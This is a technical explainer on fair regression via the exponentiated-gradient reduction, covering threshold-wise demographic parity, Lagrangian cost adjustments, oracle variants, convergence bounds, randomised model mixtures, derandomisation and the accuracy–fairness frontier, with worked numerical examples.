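Suppose there are two thresholds, 0.5 and 1, each with its own classifier. In group a, half the people get a yes at both thresholds and the other half get a no at both. In group b, half get a yes only at 0.5 and the other half only at 1. Each classifier gives a yes to half of each group, so each satisfies parity exactly. But when each person's two answers are averaged, half of group a scores 1 and the other half scores 0, while everyone in group b scores 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.75, half of group a passes and nobody in group b does.

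The problem comes from people in group b who get a no at threshold 0.5 and a yes at threshold 1. The classifier h_f can't give these answers, because if f(x) is at least 1, it is also at least 0.5.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, show that these conflicts can occur even between the best possible classifiers. They study yes/no outcomes, two groups, exact parity and predictors that do not see the protected attribute. For each threshold, they take the fair classifier with the lowest weighted error, where the relative weight of a false yes and a false no depends on the threshold. They call the classifiers nested if nobody who gets a no at one threshold gets a yes at a higher one.

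If the classifiers are nested, they combine into the best fair regression function, and each person's score is the highest threshold at which they get a yes. If they are not nested, cutting the best fair regression function at some threshold gives a worse classifier than the best fair one for that threshold. Divol and Gaucher construct examples of both situations. Earlier work that they cite found no such conflict when the predictor may use the protected attribute.

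So a university that wants one score for many later uses may have to accept slightly worse decisions at some cut-offs than it would get from a separate classifier for each one. The reduction makes this compromise by solving all N classification problems together through a single f.

The method also needs an oracle that returns classifiers of the form h_f. A standard package that receives z as one more feature might learn a classifier that sometimes switches from no to yes as z rises, which no h_f does. This is easy to prevent in linear models by fixing the coefficient on z at −1, so that the classifier outputs yes when the linear score is at least z. Agarwal and colleagues expect that most learners trained by gradient methods, including logistic regression and neural networks, can be adapted similarly.

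Divol and Gaucher object that such an oracle may not be available in practice. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), which also measures parity on a grid, says the constrained problem is difficult because the combination of yes/no indicators is neither convex nor continuous in the model's coefficients. The reduction keeps those indicators and relies on the oracle to handle the difficulty.

### What a multiplier does to the costs

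Parity has two multipliers for each group a and threshold z, one that rises when the group's share is too high and one that rises when it is too low. Only the first minus the second, written λ_{a,z}, affects the fit. This difference is positive when the algorithm needs to lower group a's share at z and negative when it needs to raise the share.

On a dataset of n students, let pₐ again be group a's share of the students. The parity gap at z is the group's average answer minus everyone's average answer:

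γ_{a,z} = (1/n) Σᵢ h_f(Xᵢ, z) · (1{Aᵢ = a}/pₐ − 1)

The Lagrangian adds λ_{a,z} γ_{a,z} for every group and threshold. To see what this does to one student in group a, collect everything that multiplies the student's answer at z. The student's own group contributes λ_{a,z}/pₐ, and the −1 in each group's gap contributes minus the sum of all groups' multipliers at z. The loss contributes c(y, z)/N. Multiplying the total by N gives the parity-adjusted cost:

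c_λ(y, a, z) = c(y, z) + N λ_{a,z}/pₐ − N Σ_{a′} λ_{a′,z}

The sum runs over all groups, including group a. For fixed multipliers, the predictor player's best response is the f whose classifier h_f has the lowest total adjusted cost.

Agarwal and colleagues derived the same adjustment in 2018 for a single yes/no decision, without the factor N. The factor appears here because the loss is an average over N answers, whereas each parity constraint concerns the answers at one threshold. In units of loss, the adjustment doesn't depend on N. Passing z adds λ_{a,z}/pₐ − Σ λ_{a′,z}, which can be negative, to the loss for a student in group a.

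Weighted by each group's share of the students, the adjustments at any threshold add up to zero. The multipliers therefore add no net reward or penalty for moving everyone's prediction past z, which makes sense because such a move changes no gap. Each member of a smaller group gets a larger adjustment. If group a makes up 20 per cent of the students and has the only multiplier at z, its members' adjustment is four times as large as everyone else's and has the opposite sign.

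With two groups, the cancellation leaves one free number per threshold. For a single yes/no decision, the 2018 paper's shortcut is to try a range of values for that number and keep the best resulting classifier. This is infeasible on a grid of 40 thresholds, since even ten values for each would give 10⁴⁰ combinations.

Negative multipliers are less of a problem here than with equal-loss constraints, because a classification row with a negative cost is an ordinary row with the label 1 and a positive weight.

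### An example with four thresholds

Suppose N = 4 and a student's label is 0.5, which is also one of the rounded labels. If the loss is half the squared error, the cost at each threshold z below the top one is z − 0.5. The costs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are therefore −0.25, 0 and 0.25. At the top threshold, the cost is 0.5/2 − 0.25/8 = 0.21875.

Suppose the two groups are equally large, and earlier models gave group 1 too many predictions at or above 0.5. The algorithm has therefore set group 1's multiplier at that threshold to 0.05, and all the other multipliers are zero. For a member of group 1, the adjustment is 4 × 0.05/0.5 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. For a member of group 2, whose multiplier is zero, only the last term remains, so the adjustment is −0.2.

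| Threshold | Cost before adjustment | Cost in group 1 | Cost in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.21875 | 0.21875 | 0.21875 |

The best grid prediction for a student is the one with the lowest running total of costs. Dividing the totals by 4 puts them in units of loss, measured from a prediction of 0:

| Prediction | Before adjustment | Group 1 | Group 2 |
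|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 0.5 | −0.0625 | −0.0125 | −0.1125 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0547 | 0.1047 | 0.0047 |

Before the adjustment, 0.25 and 0.5 are equally good because the discretised loss evaluates them at the middles of their steps, 0.375 and 0.625, which are equally far from the label. The multiplier breaks this tie differently for each group, so the best prediction becomes 0.25 for a student in group 1 and 0.5 for a student in group 2 with the same grades.

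On a finer grid, the same multiplier would affect many more students. The adjusted loss for group 1 is then close to (y − u)²/2, plus a penalty of 0.05 for any prediction of 0.5 or more. Predicting just below 0.5 gives a lower loss than predicting the label itself whenever (y − 0.5)²/2 is less than 0.05, which covers labels from 0.5 up to about 0.82. In group 2, a prediction of 0.5 or more lowers the loss by 0.05, so the best prediction rises to 0.5 for labels between about 0.18 and 0.5. These are the best predictions for each student taken alone. A real model has to fit all the students at once and usually can't adjust each prediction so precisely.

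### Three ways to carry out the fit

The derivation leads directly to cost-sensitive classification. Each student becomes N rows, one per threshold, and each row contains the student's features, the threshold and the adjusted cost. For a weighted classifier, the sign of the cost determines the label and its absolute value is the weight. In the example, the row at threshold 0.5 has a weight of 0.2 for both students, but the label is 0 for the student in group 1 and 1 for the student in group 2.

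If the oracle is exact, this gives the true best response, but the dataset is large. A thousand students and 40 thresholds make 40,000 rows, and the algorithm needs a new fit in every round. In the theory, the grid also gets finer as the data grow, with N typically proportional to √n. If N = √n, a million students would need a billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues ran this version only on their three small datasets, each with about a thousand training examples.

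Their oracle solved a linear programme for the hinge loss, so even this version found only an approximate best response in their experiments.

Least squares avoids the extra rows by adding up the costs before the fit. For a student with label y in group a, the adjusted loss of a prediction u is

g_λ(y, a, u) = (1/N) Σ_{z ≤ u} c_λ(y, a, z)

The second table above lists this function for the example. For each student, Agarwal and colleagues find the prediction U with the lowest adjusted loss and use it as the student's new label. They then fit f by minimising Σ (Uᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² over the original n students. In the example, students whose original label is 0.5 get the new label 0.25 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2.

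The targets take little computation because they depend only on the rounded label and the group. With N = 40 there are at most 80 rounded labels, so two groups have at most 160 different targets, and computing each one takes one pass through 40 costs.

When all the multipliers are zero, each target lies within one grid step of the student's original label, so the fit is almost the same as ordinary least squares. This happens in the first round because the too-high and too-low multipliers start out equal and cancel.

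Risk minimisation uses the same targets but keeps the university's own loss. This matters when the loss is not squared error, for example when the university predicts the chance of a yes/no outcome with logistic regression, for which many packages accept only the labels 0 and 1. The method gives each student two rows with different labels and chooses weights that add up to 1, so that the combined loss is lowest at the target U. For a target probability of 0.25, the row with label 1 has a weight of 0.25 and the row with label 0 has a weight of 0.75. If the model's score is not a probability, U must be converted to one before it is used as the weight. For squared error, one row per student is enough, because the single label U gives the same fit as a weighted pair of labels with mean U.

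| Method | What the oracle receives | Rows for n = 1,000 and N = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-sensitive classification | each student at each threshold, with an adjusted cost | 40,000 |
| Least squares | each student once, with an altered label | 1,000 |
| Risk minimisation | each student twice, with two weighted labels | 2,000 |

### Why the smaller datasets give only approximate answers

Agarwal and colleagues call the least-squares and risk-minimisation versions heuristics. Both replace the adjusted loss with a convex function that has its minimum at the same point but may have a completely different shape elsewhere. The shape matters because the model cannot match every student's target exactly. The targets depend on the label, which is never an input to the model, and on the group, which may not be an input either. Students with the same features can therefore have different targets, but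 the model gives them the same prediction. The best prediction for them depends on how fast each student's adjusted loss rises away from the target.

For example, suppose N is still 4 and the groups are still equal, but the multiplier on group 1 at threshold 0.5 rises to 0.25. Two students, one from each group, have identical features and a perfect grade average, so both have the label 1. The adjustment at 0.5 is now 1 for the student in group 1 and −1 for the student in group 2.

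The first student's adjusted costs at the four thresholds are −0.75, 0.5, −0.25 and about −0.03. The running total is lowest at the first threshold, so this student's target is 0.25. The second student's costs are all negative, so that student's target is 1. Least squares predicts the average of the two targets, 0.625, for both students, and this rounds down to 0.5.

The true best response is to predict 1 for both students. The model can't tell them apart, so any prediction moves both groups' shares by the same amount and doesn't affect parity. In the cost-sensitive version, the two adjustments cancel, leaving only the original costs, which are negative at every threshold. Least squares doesn't find this solution because it reduces the first student's adjusted loss to a single target of 0.25. A prediction of 1 is farthest from that target and so ranks worst for that student, but on the adjusted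 loss it is the second best of the five grid predictions.

The heuristics also don't account for how much each student's adjusted loss depends on the prediction. A student whose adjusted loss is almost flat affects the fit as much as one whose adjusted loss rises sharply when the prediction changes slightly.

Measured accuracy was mostly similar across the three versions in the 2019 experiments, so errors as large as the one in this example can't have been typical. Such errors should matter most when the multipliers are large, which usually happens when the tolerance is tight, because small multipliers keep the adjusted loss close to the original loss and the altered labels close to the real ones.

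## What is guaranteed, and why is the result a random mixture of models?

Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that both algorithms stop after a limited number of rounds and return a mixture close to the best one that meets the constraints. The proofs assume that every oracle call finds the exact best response. The least-squares and risk-minimisation shortcuts for parity don't do this, so it matters how much of the guarantee still holds when the oracle is inexact.

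### The guarantees

On the training data, the parity algorithm stops after at most

16 B² ln(2|A|N + 1) / ν²

rounds, where |A| is the number of groups. Let Q be any mixture that meets the constraints on the same data. The returned mixture Q̂ then satisfies

loss(Q̂) ≤ loss(Q) + 2ν

gap of Q̂ ≤ ε + (2 + 2ν)/B, for every group and threshold

where the loss is the discretised one. For bounded group loss, the maximum is 4B² ln(|A| + 1)/ν² rounds. The extra loss is again at most 2ν, and if the limits are achievable, no group's loss exceeds ζ by more than (1 + 2ν)/B.

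The university cares about future applicants, whose averages will differ from those in the training data by an amount that depends on how flexible the model class is. The proofs measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in the class can match n random coin flips. For most common classes, including linear models with bounded coefficients and neural networks, this complexity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

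The theorem for parity assumes that the algorithm is run with a slightly looser tolerance, ε + C′/√nₐ, so that chance differences in the sample don't rule out a predictor that is fair in the population. B and N must grow in proportion to √n, and ν must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Then, with high probability, the mixture's expected loss on new people is within about 1/√n of the best achievable, and its gap exceeds ε by at most about 1/√nₐ at every cut-off. Both bounds omit constants and logarithms. The theorem for bounded group loss has the same form, and adds that if the algorithm reports infeasibility, the limits cannot be met in the population.

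The constants are large. With two groups, 40 thresholds and 95 per cent confidence, C′ must be at least 6.2 even for the simplest model class. For a group of 1,000 people, this loosens the tolerance by 0.2.

Parity can also need more data than bounded group loss. Its bound depends on the complexity of the yes/no classifiers obtained by cutting f at a threshold, while the bound for group loss depends on the complexity of f itself. A small change in a prediction changes the loss only slightly but can flip the classification at a threshold. For linear models with bounded coefficients, the complexity of f can stay low regardless of the number of features, but the complexity of the thresholded classifiers generally grows with that number. Agarwal and colleagues believe this difference is unavoidable.

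In their 2018 paper, Agarwal and colleagues separated the error into three sources. For parity they contribute as follows, in addition to the error from the grid:

| Source | Extra loss | Extra gap | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite data | about 1/√n | about 1/√nₐ | more people, especially in small groups |
| Multiplier bound B | none | 2/B | a larger B, with rounds growing as B² |
| Stopping accuracy ν | 2ν | 2ν/B | a smaller ν, with rounds growing as 1/ν² |

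More computation can make the errors from B and ν as small as the user likes, but only more data can reduce the sampling error.

### Why repeated play approaches an equilibrium

The proof starts from the regret of the multiplier player. This is how much more the player could have earned, on average per round, by using the best fixed set of multipliers throughout. For the exponentiated-gradient update, the regret after T rounds is at most

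r = B ln(K + 1)/(ηT) + ηρ²B

where K is the number of constraints, η is the step size and ρ is the most by which any model can violate a constraint. This holds for any sequence of models, however unhelpful. Setting η = ν/(2ρ²B) makes the last term equal to ν/2, and the first term falls to ν/2 after 4ρ²B² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds. Parity has 2|A|N constraints and ρ = 2, while bounded group loss has |A| constraints and ρ = 1. Substituting these values gives the two limits on the number of rounds.

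Low regret leads to an approximate equilibrium because the other player always gives a best response. Let f_t and λ_t be the choices in round t, and let Q̂ and λ̂ be their averages. The Lagrangian L is linear in the mixture and in the multipliers, so the value at an average is the average of the values. For any fixed multipliers λ,

L(Q̂, λ) = average of L(f_t, λ)

≤ average of L(f_t, λ_t) + r, because the regret is at most r

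≤ average of L(Q̂, λ_t) + r, because f_t was the best response to λ_t

= L(Q̂, λ̂) + r

So the multiplier player can gain at most r by switching from λ̂ to anything else. Similarly, for any other mixture Q,

L(Q, λ̂) = average of L(Q, λ_t)

≥ average of L(f_t, λ_t), because f_t was the best response

≥ average of L(f_t, λ̂) − r, because the regret is at most r

= L(Q̂, λ̂) − r

and the predictor player can't gain more than r either.

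It remains to turn the equilibrium into statements about loss and fairness. Suppose Q̂ violates its worst constraint by v. The multiplier player could put all of B on that constraint, which would make the payoff loss(Q̂) + Bv. If the predictor player switched to a mixture Q that meets every constraint, the payoff would be at most loss(Q), because the multipliers would add nothing. When the algorithm stops, the two players' possible gains add up to at most 2ν, so

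loss(Q̂) + Bv ≤ loss(Q) + 2ν

Dropping Bv gives the guarantee on the loss, and rearranging instead gives v ≤ (loss(Q) − loss(Q̂) + 2ν)/B. Agarwal and colleagues bound the difference in losses by 1 for bounded group loss and by 2 for parity, where the yes/no costs range from −1 to 1.

### The bounds in numbers

With two groups, N = 40, B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the parity algorithm may need 3.25 million rounds, and the result may still have a gap 0.21 above the tolerance. Its loss, measured as half the squared error, may be 0.1 above the best. This is almost no guarantee, because predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a loss of at most 0.125.

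Each round can take two oracle calls. Agarwal and colleagues timed one call on data from 1,000 law students at 3.5 seconds for least squares and 19 seconds for cost-sensitive classification. At those speeds, 3.25 million rounds would take nearly nine months with least squares and almost four years with cost-sensitive classification. Reducing the extra gap to 0.01 with ν = 0.005 requires B = 201 and raises the limit to about 130 billion rounds.

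The limit is no lower with the theorem's settings, where B and N equal √n and ν equals 1/√n. It is about 78 million rounds for 1,000 people and 9.6 billion for 10,000, and it grows as n², apart from a logarithmic factor.

The theorem's bound of 0.21 is much looser than necessary for squared error, as the last inequality shows. A constant prediction always satisfies parity, so it can serve as Q if the model class contains constants. Predicting 0.5 for everyone has a discretised loss of at most 0.132, whatever the labels. The violation is therefore at most (0.132 + 0.1)/10, or about 0.023, which is about a ninth of the theorem's bound.

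In practice, the algorithm usually passes its stopping test much sooner. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the number of oracle calls against the tolerance on five datasets, which would have been impractical if each run had needed millions of calls. A worked example for the fairness toolkit AIF360, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, used 29 calls on a yes/no task.

The worst-case theory guarantees nothing useful after so few rounds. With bounded group loss, two groups and B = 10, the regret bound after Fairlearn's default maximum of 50 rounds is about 3 even with the best step size, although no loss can exceed 1. Fairlearn's documentation gives a more informative guarantee, based on the measured gains, that the error exceeds the best possible by at most twice the measured gap. A user whose run ended at the 50-round limit should therefore check that gap before relying on the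 result.

### When the oracle is not exact

For bounded group loss with squared error and linear models, the oracle is exact, so the training guarantee holds as long as the predictions stay between 0 and 1.

None of the parity versions tested in 2019 had an exact oracle. Even the cost-sensitive version used hinge loss, which grows as a wrong prediction gets further from the threshold. One large error can therefore outweigh several small ones, even though the true objective counts errors with the same weight equally. On the Adult income data, the regression method did slightly but significantly worse than the 2018 classification method, and Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to their least-squares and logistic shortcuts.

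With neural networks, the weighted loss has many local minima, and training may stop at a model that is far from the best without any sign of this. One check that takes little compute is to score the models from earlier rounds on the current weights. If one of them has a lower weighted loss than the new model, the oracle has missed the best model's loss by at least that difference. Passing the check doesn't prove that the new model is the best.

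Several analyses allow for such errors. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) defines an approximate oracle as one that comes within a fixed amount of the minimum for every non-negative combination of the objective and the constraints, and calls this a standard assumption. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) proves that the oracle's error adds to a convergence bound that otherwise shrinks as 1/√T, so more rounds reduce the error from the game but not the error from the oracle.

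*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* gives a similar result for classification with any number of classes and several fairness definitions at once. If every fit comes within τ of the best response, the total gain available to the two players after T rounds is at most a constant times B√(ln(K + 1)/T), plus τ. The paper reports fairness improvements of up to 92 per cent in experiments on seven multi-class and three binary datasets.

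But its algorithm may not satisfy its own assumption when there are more than two classes. For each person, it computes a weight for every class but keeps only the highest-weighted class as the new label. A classifier trained on these labels treats all other answers as equally wrong, even if one is nearly as good as the best. This loses information, much as reducing the adjusted loss to a single target does in fair regression, so τ could be large. The good experimental results are evidence that the method works on those datasets, but they don't show that τ is small.

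Raising the multiplier bound B doesn't necessarily reduce the constraint violation caused by a poor oracle. An oracle error of τ can add about τ/B to the violation, but larger multipliers also increase the weights in each fit. If the oracle typically misses the minimum by 1 per cent of the total weighted loss, τ grows roughly in proportion to B when the multipliers are near their limit, so τ/B stays about the same.

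An inexact oracle also affects the stopping test, because the algorithm calls the oracle to measure how much the predictor player could gain. If the oracle misses a better model, the algorithm underestimates this gain and can stop too soon. One can still calculate the constraint violation directly from the group shares or group losses of the returned mixture. This verifies whether the mixture is fair on the training data, but not whether it is the most accurate fair mixture.

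### Why a mixture can beat every single model

Suppose 80 per cent of students are in group a. Half of them have the label 0.2, the other half have 0.8, and a model can use their features to distinguish the two halves. The other 20 per cent are in group b. They all have the same features and the label 0.5.

A single model must give everyone in group b the same prediction. If it satisfies parity exactly, it must also give that prediction to everyone in group a. The best choice is 0.5, which has no loss in group b and a loss of 0.045 in group a, for an overall loss of 0.036.

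The best mixture chooses between two models with equal probability. Both predict 0.26 for one half of group a and 0.74 for the other. One predicts 0.26 for everyone in group b, and the other predicts 0.74. Across the two models, half of each group's predictions are 0.26 and half are 0.74, so parity holds exactly. The overall loss is 0.0072, a fifth of the best single model's.

*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that the same thing happens with yes/no decisions. When many people have the same estimated chance of a yes, a classifier that randomises among them can, on some performance measures, do systematically better than any deterministic one. A deterministic classifier has to give them all the same answer, which can change a group's share of yes answers by too much at once.

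Another reason to mix, besides ties, is that a mixture can reach combinations of loss and gap that no single model in a restricted class achieves, as in the earlier example of an accurate model and a constant predictor.

### The objections to randomness

In the example, every student in group b should get 0.5, but a coin flip decides whether each gets 0.26 or 0.74. Parity holds because identical students get different scores arbitrarily, which would be hard to defend to a student who lost a scholarship as a result.

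The university could also get different predictions for the same student on different days. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the software draws a model separately for each person, so repeated calls with the same features may give different results. Fixing the random seed makes a run reproducible, but the draw is still arbitrary. Drawing one model for the whole year's applicants would give people with the same features the same prediction, but in the example everyone in group b would get 0.26 or everyone in it would get 0.74. Either model alone has a gap of 0.4, so parity would hold only on average over many years.

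Randomness can also damage rankings. Two students scored by different models may end up in the wrong order even if each model ranks them correctly. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) report a large effect of this kind for yes/no tasks in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. They applied the exponentiated-gradient reduction to XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on 12 tasks and measured ranking quality by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The reduction lowered AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70 but barely changed accuracy, from 0.780 to about 0.777. Their own method, a network trained in advance on many synthetic tables, kept an AUC of 0.803 at one setting, with a lower accuracy of 0.752.

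Kenfack and colleagues attribute the drop in AUC to the randomised ensembles, which give up calibrated scores to satisfy the constraint. Much of the drop may come from replacing scores with yes/no answers. The AUC of a yes/no output is the average of the share of positives that get a yes and the share of negatives that get a no. It is usually well below the AUC of the score behind the decision. In fair regression, each model in the mixture returns a full score, so there is no reason to expect a drop of the same size. The study doesn't test this.

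The study's tolerance settings are also puzzling. With the parity constraint, the measured disparity stayed between 0.062 and 0.072 for tolerances from 0.01 to 0.7, compared with 0.100 for ordinary XGBoost. At a tolerance of 0.7, the constraint should have had no effect. This pattern would make sense if the study varied Fairlearn's `eps` setting, which no longer controls the tolerance. In that case, the results provide little evidence about how AUC depends on the tolerance.

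### Averaging works for group losses but not for parity

The simplest way to remove the randomness is to give each person the average of the models' predictions, weighted by the models' probabilities. If the loss is convex, as squared and absolute error are, each person's loss from the averaged prediction is no higher than the weighted average of their losses from the individual models. The same is then true for each group and for the population, so under bounded group loss the averaged predictor meets every limit that the mixture met, and its overall loss is no higher.

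The average of linear models is also a linear model, so the user gets a single set of coefficients. Fairlearn's `predict` function still draws at random, but the fitted object stores the models as `predictors_` and their probabilities as `weights_`, so the average is easy to compute. Bounded group loss is the only regression constraint in Fairlearn's reductions, so users can avoid randomness entirely with squared or absolute error.

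Averaging can break parity, just as it did with separately trained classifiers. Suppose two models each predict 0 or 1, and the groups are equally large:

| People | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of group 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other half of group 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half of group 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other half of group 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each model satisfies parity exactly, and so does an even mixture of them. But averaging their predictions produces a gap of 0.25 at a cut-off of 0.75, because half of group 2 passes and nobody in group 1 does.

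The models' scores differ only for individuals in group 1, so averaging them narrows the spread of scores in that group alone. Averaging may do little harm if the scores differ by about the same amount in every group, but the disparity needs to be measured again afterwards.

### Choosing a single model, or fewer models

Grid search is a shortcut that avoids randomness by trying a range of multipliers and keeping the best resulting model. The reasoning is that every model in an exact equilibrium mixture is a best response to the same multipliers, so a grid that includes those multipliers will find one of those models.

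Agarwal and colleagues tested grid search for classification in 2018. It sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but it closely matched the full algorithm on test data. For a yes/no decision with four groups, the scan has three dimensions under parity and six under equalised odds, which requires parity separately among people with each true label. They thought both scans would take too much computation. Bounded group loss with two groups needs a scan over only two multipliers.

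When a problem has many constraints, the algorithm can find the multipliers first. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) then fixes the averaged multipliers from the game and fits one more model, accepting that it may be less accurate or mildly violate the constraints. The violation can be larger than that, as in the example with identical students in group b, where the two models are equally good responses to the equilibrium multipliers and each has a gap of 0.4. A single fit should work better when few people share the same features and the model class is rich enough to separate them.

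Sparse mixtures keep the randomness but use fewer models. By a standard result in linear programming, some optimal mixture uses at most one more model than there are constraints. The limit is three models for bounded group loss with two groups, and 161 for parity with two groups and 40 thresholds. The number needed is often much smaller because only constraints that hold with equality count. Using fewer models saves storage and makes the mixture easier to inspect, but it doesn't help a student who objects to the random draw.

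### Replacing the coin with a fixed rule

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a deterministic classifier can imitate a random one. Its approach replaces the coin flip with a hash of the person's features, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same features. Across many people, each answer is given about as often as under the random classifier, and someone who reapplies with the same features gets the same answer.

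According to a NeurIPS (2019) review published with the paper, the deterministic classifiers performed close to the random ones and better than a simple threshold. More hash bins improved group fairness but made the relation between features and predictions less orderly.

Hashing can't separate people with identical features. In the example, all of group b would get the same hash and therefore the same model, so the gap would be 0.4 again. Cotter and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any deterministic imitation, and the bound depends on how much of the population shares the same estimated probability. Adding an application number to the hash would break the ties and restore parity, but then identical students would again get different predictions.

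People who are merely similar have the same problem, because a tiny difference in one grade can produce a completely different hash. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that the construction typically gives similar people very different predictions, as Cotter and colleagues themselves observed. It proposes a procedure that approximately preserves both the overall shares and similar treatment of similar people, provided the random classifier already treats them similarly. The procedure also makes the system harder to game, since an applicant can't change the outcome by making trivial changes to the features until the hash is favourable.

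Okoroafor's 2026 work on multi-group learning includes another way to remove randomness, intended to give the same patient the same prediction every time. The method divides the inputs into cells using a computable order, such as alphabetical order, and fixes one random number per cell. It handles repeated inputs separately. It needs no further oracle calls, but each prediction is slower. The guarantee covers excess loss, so it doesn't carry over to parity.

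## What does epsilon control, and how is it chosen?

Epsilon (ε) is the largest gap that the parity constraint allows between any group and the whole population. The theory does not determine its value, and the algorithm accepts any ε from 0 to 1, so the user needs to know how much a tighter tolerance reduces accuracy and whether the data are good enough to check the result.

### The shape of the frontier

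V(ε) is the lowest expected loss that a randomised predictor can reach with a worst gap of at most ε. The graph of V is the accuracy–fairness frontier.

The lowest achievable loss, V, never rises as ε grows, because every predictor that meets a tolerance of 0.05 also meets a tolerance of 0.1. V is constant once ε reaches the largest disparity of the unconstrained model. If that disparity is 0.2, any tolerance of 0.2 or more gives the same lowest loss.

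V is also convex. We can choose between the best predictors for two tolerances with equal probability. The loss of this mixture is the average of their losses, and its worst gap is at most the average of the two tolerances. So V at the midpoint is no higher than the average of V at the two tolerances. The same argument works for any other probabilities.

The frontier may not have this shape if only single models are allowed. Suppose F contains only the two models from an earlier example: an accurate one with loss 0.005 and a worst gap of 0.2, and a constant with loss 0.009 and no gap. Without mixing, the lowest loss is 0.009 for every ε below 0.2 and drops to 0.005 at ε = 0.2. Mixing the two models makes the lowest loss fall along the straight line 0.009 − 0.02ε as ε rises from 0 to 0.2.

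Because of convexity, the first reductions in disparity are the cheapest. Going from 0.2 to 0.15 never costs more than going from 0.15 to 0.1. Convexity also limits the price before anyone runs the algorithm. Let L₀ and d be the loss and disparity of the unconstrained model, and let L_c be the loss of the best constant prediction. If F contains constants, then for any ε up to d

V(ε) ≤ L₀ + (1 − ε/d)(L_c − L₀)

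The right-hand side is the loss from mixing those two models. If the reduction's final training loss is above this line, it has done worse than a random choice between two models that are easy to fit, probably because the oracle is poor or there were too few rounds.

The frontier depends on the features and the model class. Adding a feature or allowing more complex models can lower the whole curve, so a steep frontier does not show that fairness on the task always requires a large loss of accuracy.

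### The slope is minus the sum of the multipliers

The Lagrangian for parity has two terms for each group and threshold, λ⁺(γ − ε) and λ⁻(−γ − ε), where γ is the gap and λ⁺ and λ⁻ are the multipliers. Let S be the sum of all the multipliers at an exact equilibrium for the tolerance ε. Epsilon enters the Lagrangian only through the term −εS.

Now change the tolerance to ε′ but keep the multipliers fixed. The lowest value of the Lagrangian was V(ε), and it becomes V(ε) − S(ε′ − ε). A predictor that meets the new tolerance has a loss at least as high as its Lagrangian, because the terms added for satisfied constraints are zero or negative. Therefore

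V(ε′) ≥ V(ε) − S(ε′ − ε)

This holds whether ε′ is larger or smaller than ε. The line with slope −S touches the frontier at ε and never goes above it, so the frontier's slope there is −S. At a corner, several sets of multipliers can solve the problem, and each gives its own line.

In the two-model example, S is 0.02 at every tolerance between 0 and 0.2, so loosening the tolerance by 0.01 in that range lowers the loss by 0.0002. If each group has its own tolerance, the slope of the loss with respect to one group's tolerance is minus the sum of that group's multipliers.

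The same argument applies to bounded group loss, with ζ in place of ε, and the earlier example of a constant prediction gives a direct check. There, 80 per cent of the students have the label 0.2 and the other 20 per cent, group b, have the label 0.8. When the limit on group b binds, the prediction is u = 0.8 − √(2ζ), and the overall loss works out as

V(ζ) = 0.144 + ζ − 0.48√(2ζ)

The slope of this curve is 1 − 0.48/√(2ζ). At ζ = 0.08 it is 1 − 0.48/0.4 = −0.2, which matches the multiplier of 0.2. At ζ = 0.045, the smallest feasible limit and the left end of the curve, the slope is −0.6, which again matches the multiplier. At ζ = 0.1152, group b's loss under the ordinary fit, the slope is zero and the curve joins its flat part smoothly.

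The multipliers from an actual run can be a poor guide to the slope. The earlier run at ζ = 0.08 stopped with averaged multipliers of about 0.1 and 0.4, which would suggest a slope of −0.5. Running the algorithm at two nearby tolerances and comparing the losses is usually safer.

### Two groups can differ by more than epsilon

At a given cut-off, the share of one group that passes can be ε above the population's share while another group's is ε below, so the two groups can differ by 2ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, if 50 per cent of the population passes, 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another could pass.

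With two groups, the allowed difference in pass rates depends on the groups' sizes. Suppose the groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the population, and their pass rates differ by D. Their gaps from the population's pass rate are then (1 − p)D and pD. The smaller group has the larger gap, so D can be at most ε divided by the larger group's share. With equal groups and ε = 0.05, the pass rates can differ by 0.1. If one group makes up 90 per cent of the population, they can differ by only 0.056.

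The same pass rates can meet a tolerance one year and fail it the next if the groups' relative sizes change. If two groups have pass rates of 50 and 42 per cent, each is 0.04 from the overall rate when the groups are equal in size, but the smaller group is 0.072 from it when it makes up a tenth of the applicants. A university that cares mainly about the difference between the groups' pass rates, D, should report that as well. With three or more groups, the pass rates of two small groups can differ by 2ε and still meet the tolerance, however small the groups are.

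### Epsilon and the algorithm's other settings

Several of the algorithm's other settings are easy to confuse with ε, partly because they are also small numbers or have similar names in software.

| Quantity | What it sets | Unit | Name in Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | largest gap allowed in the population | share of people | none |
| ε̂, the empirical slack | largest gap allowed on the training data | share of people | `difference_bound`, for yes/no tasks only |
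| ζ | largest average loss allowed in a group | loss | `upper_bound` |
| B | largest sum of the multipliers | for parity, loss per unit of gap | set through `eps` |
| ν | how close to equilibrium the algorithm must come | loss | `nu` |
| α = 1/N | spacing of the thresholds | score | none |

The software uses only the training data, so the tolerance it receives is ε̂. The theory sets ε̂ slightly above ε to allow for sampling error, and this looser tolerance protects accuracy. A user who mainly wants to keep the gap among future applicants below ε should instead set ε̂ below ε. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues varied ε̂ and measured the resulting disparity.

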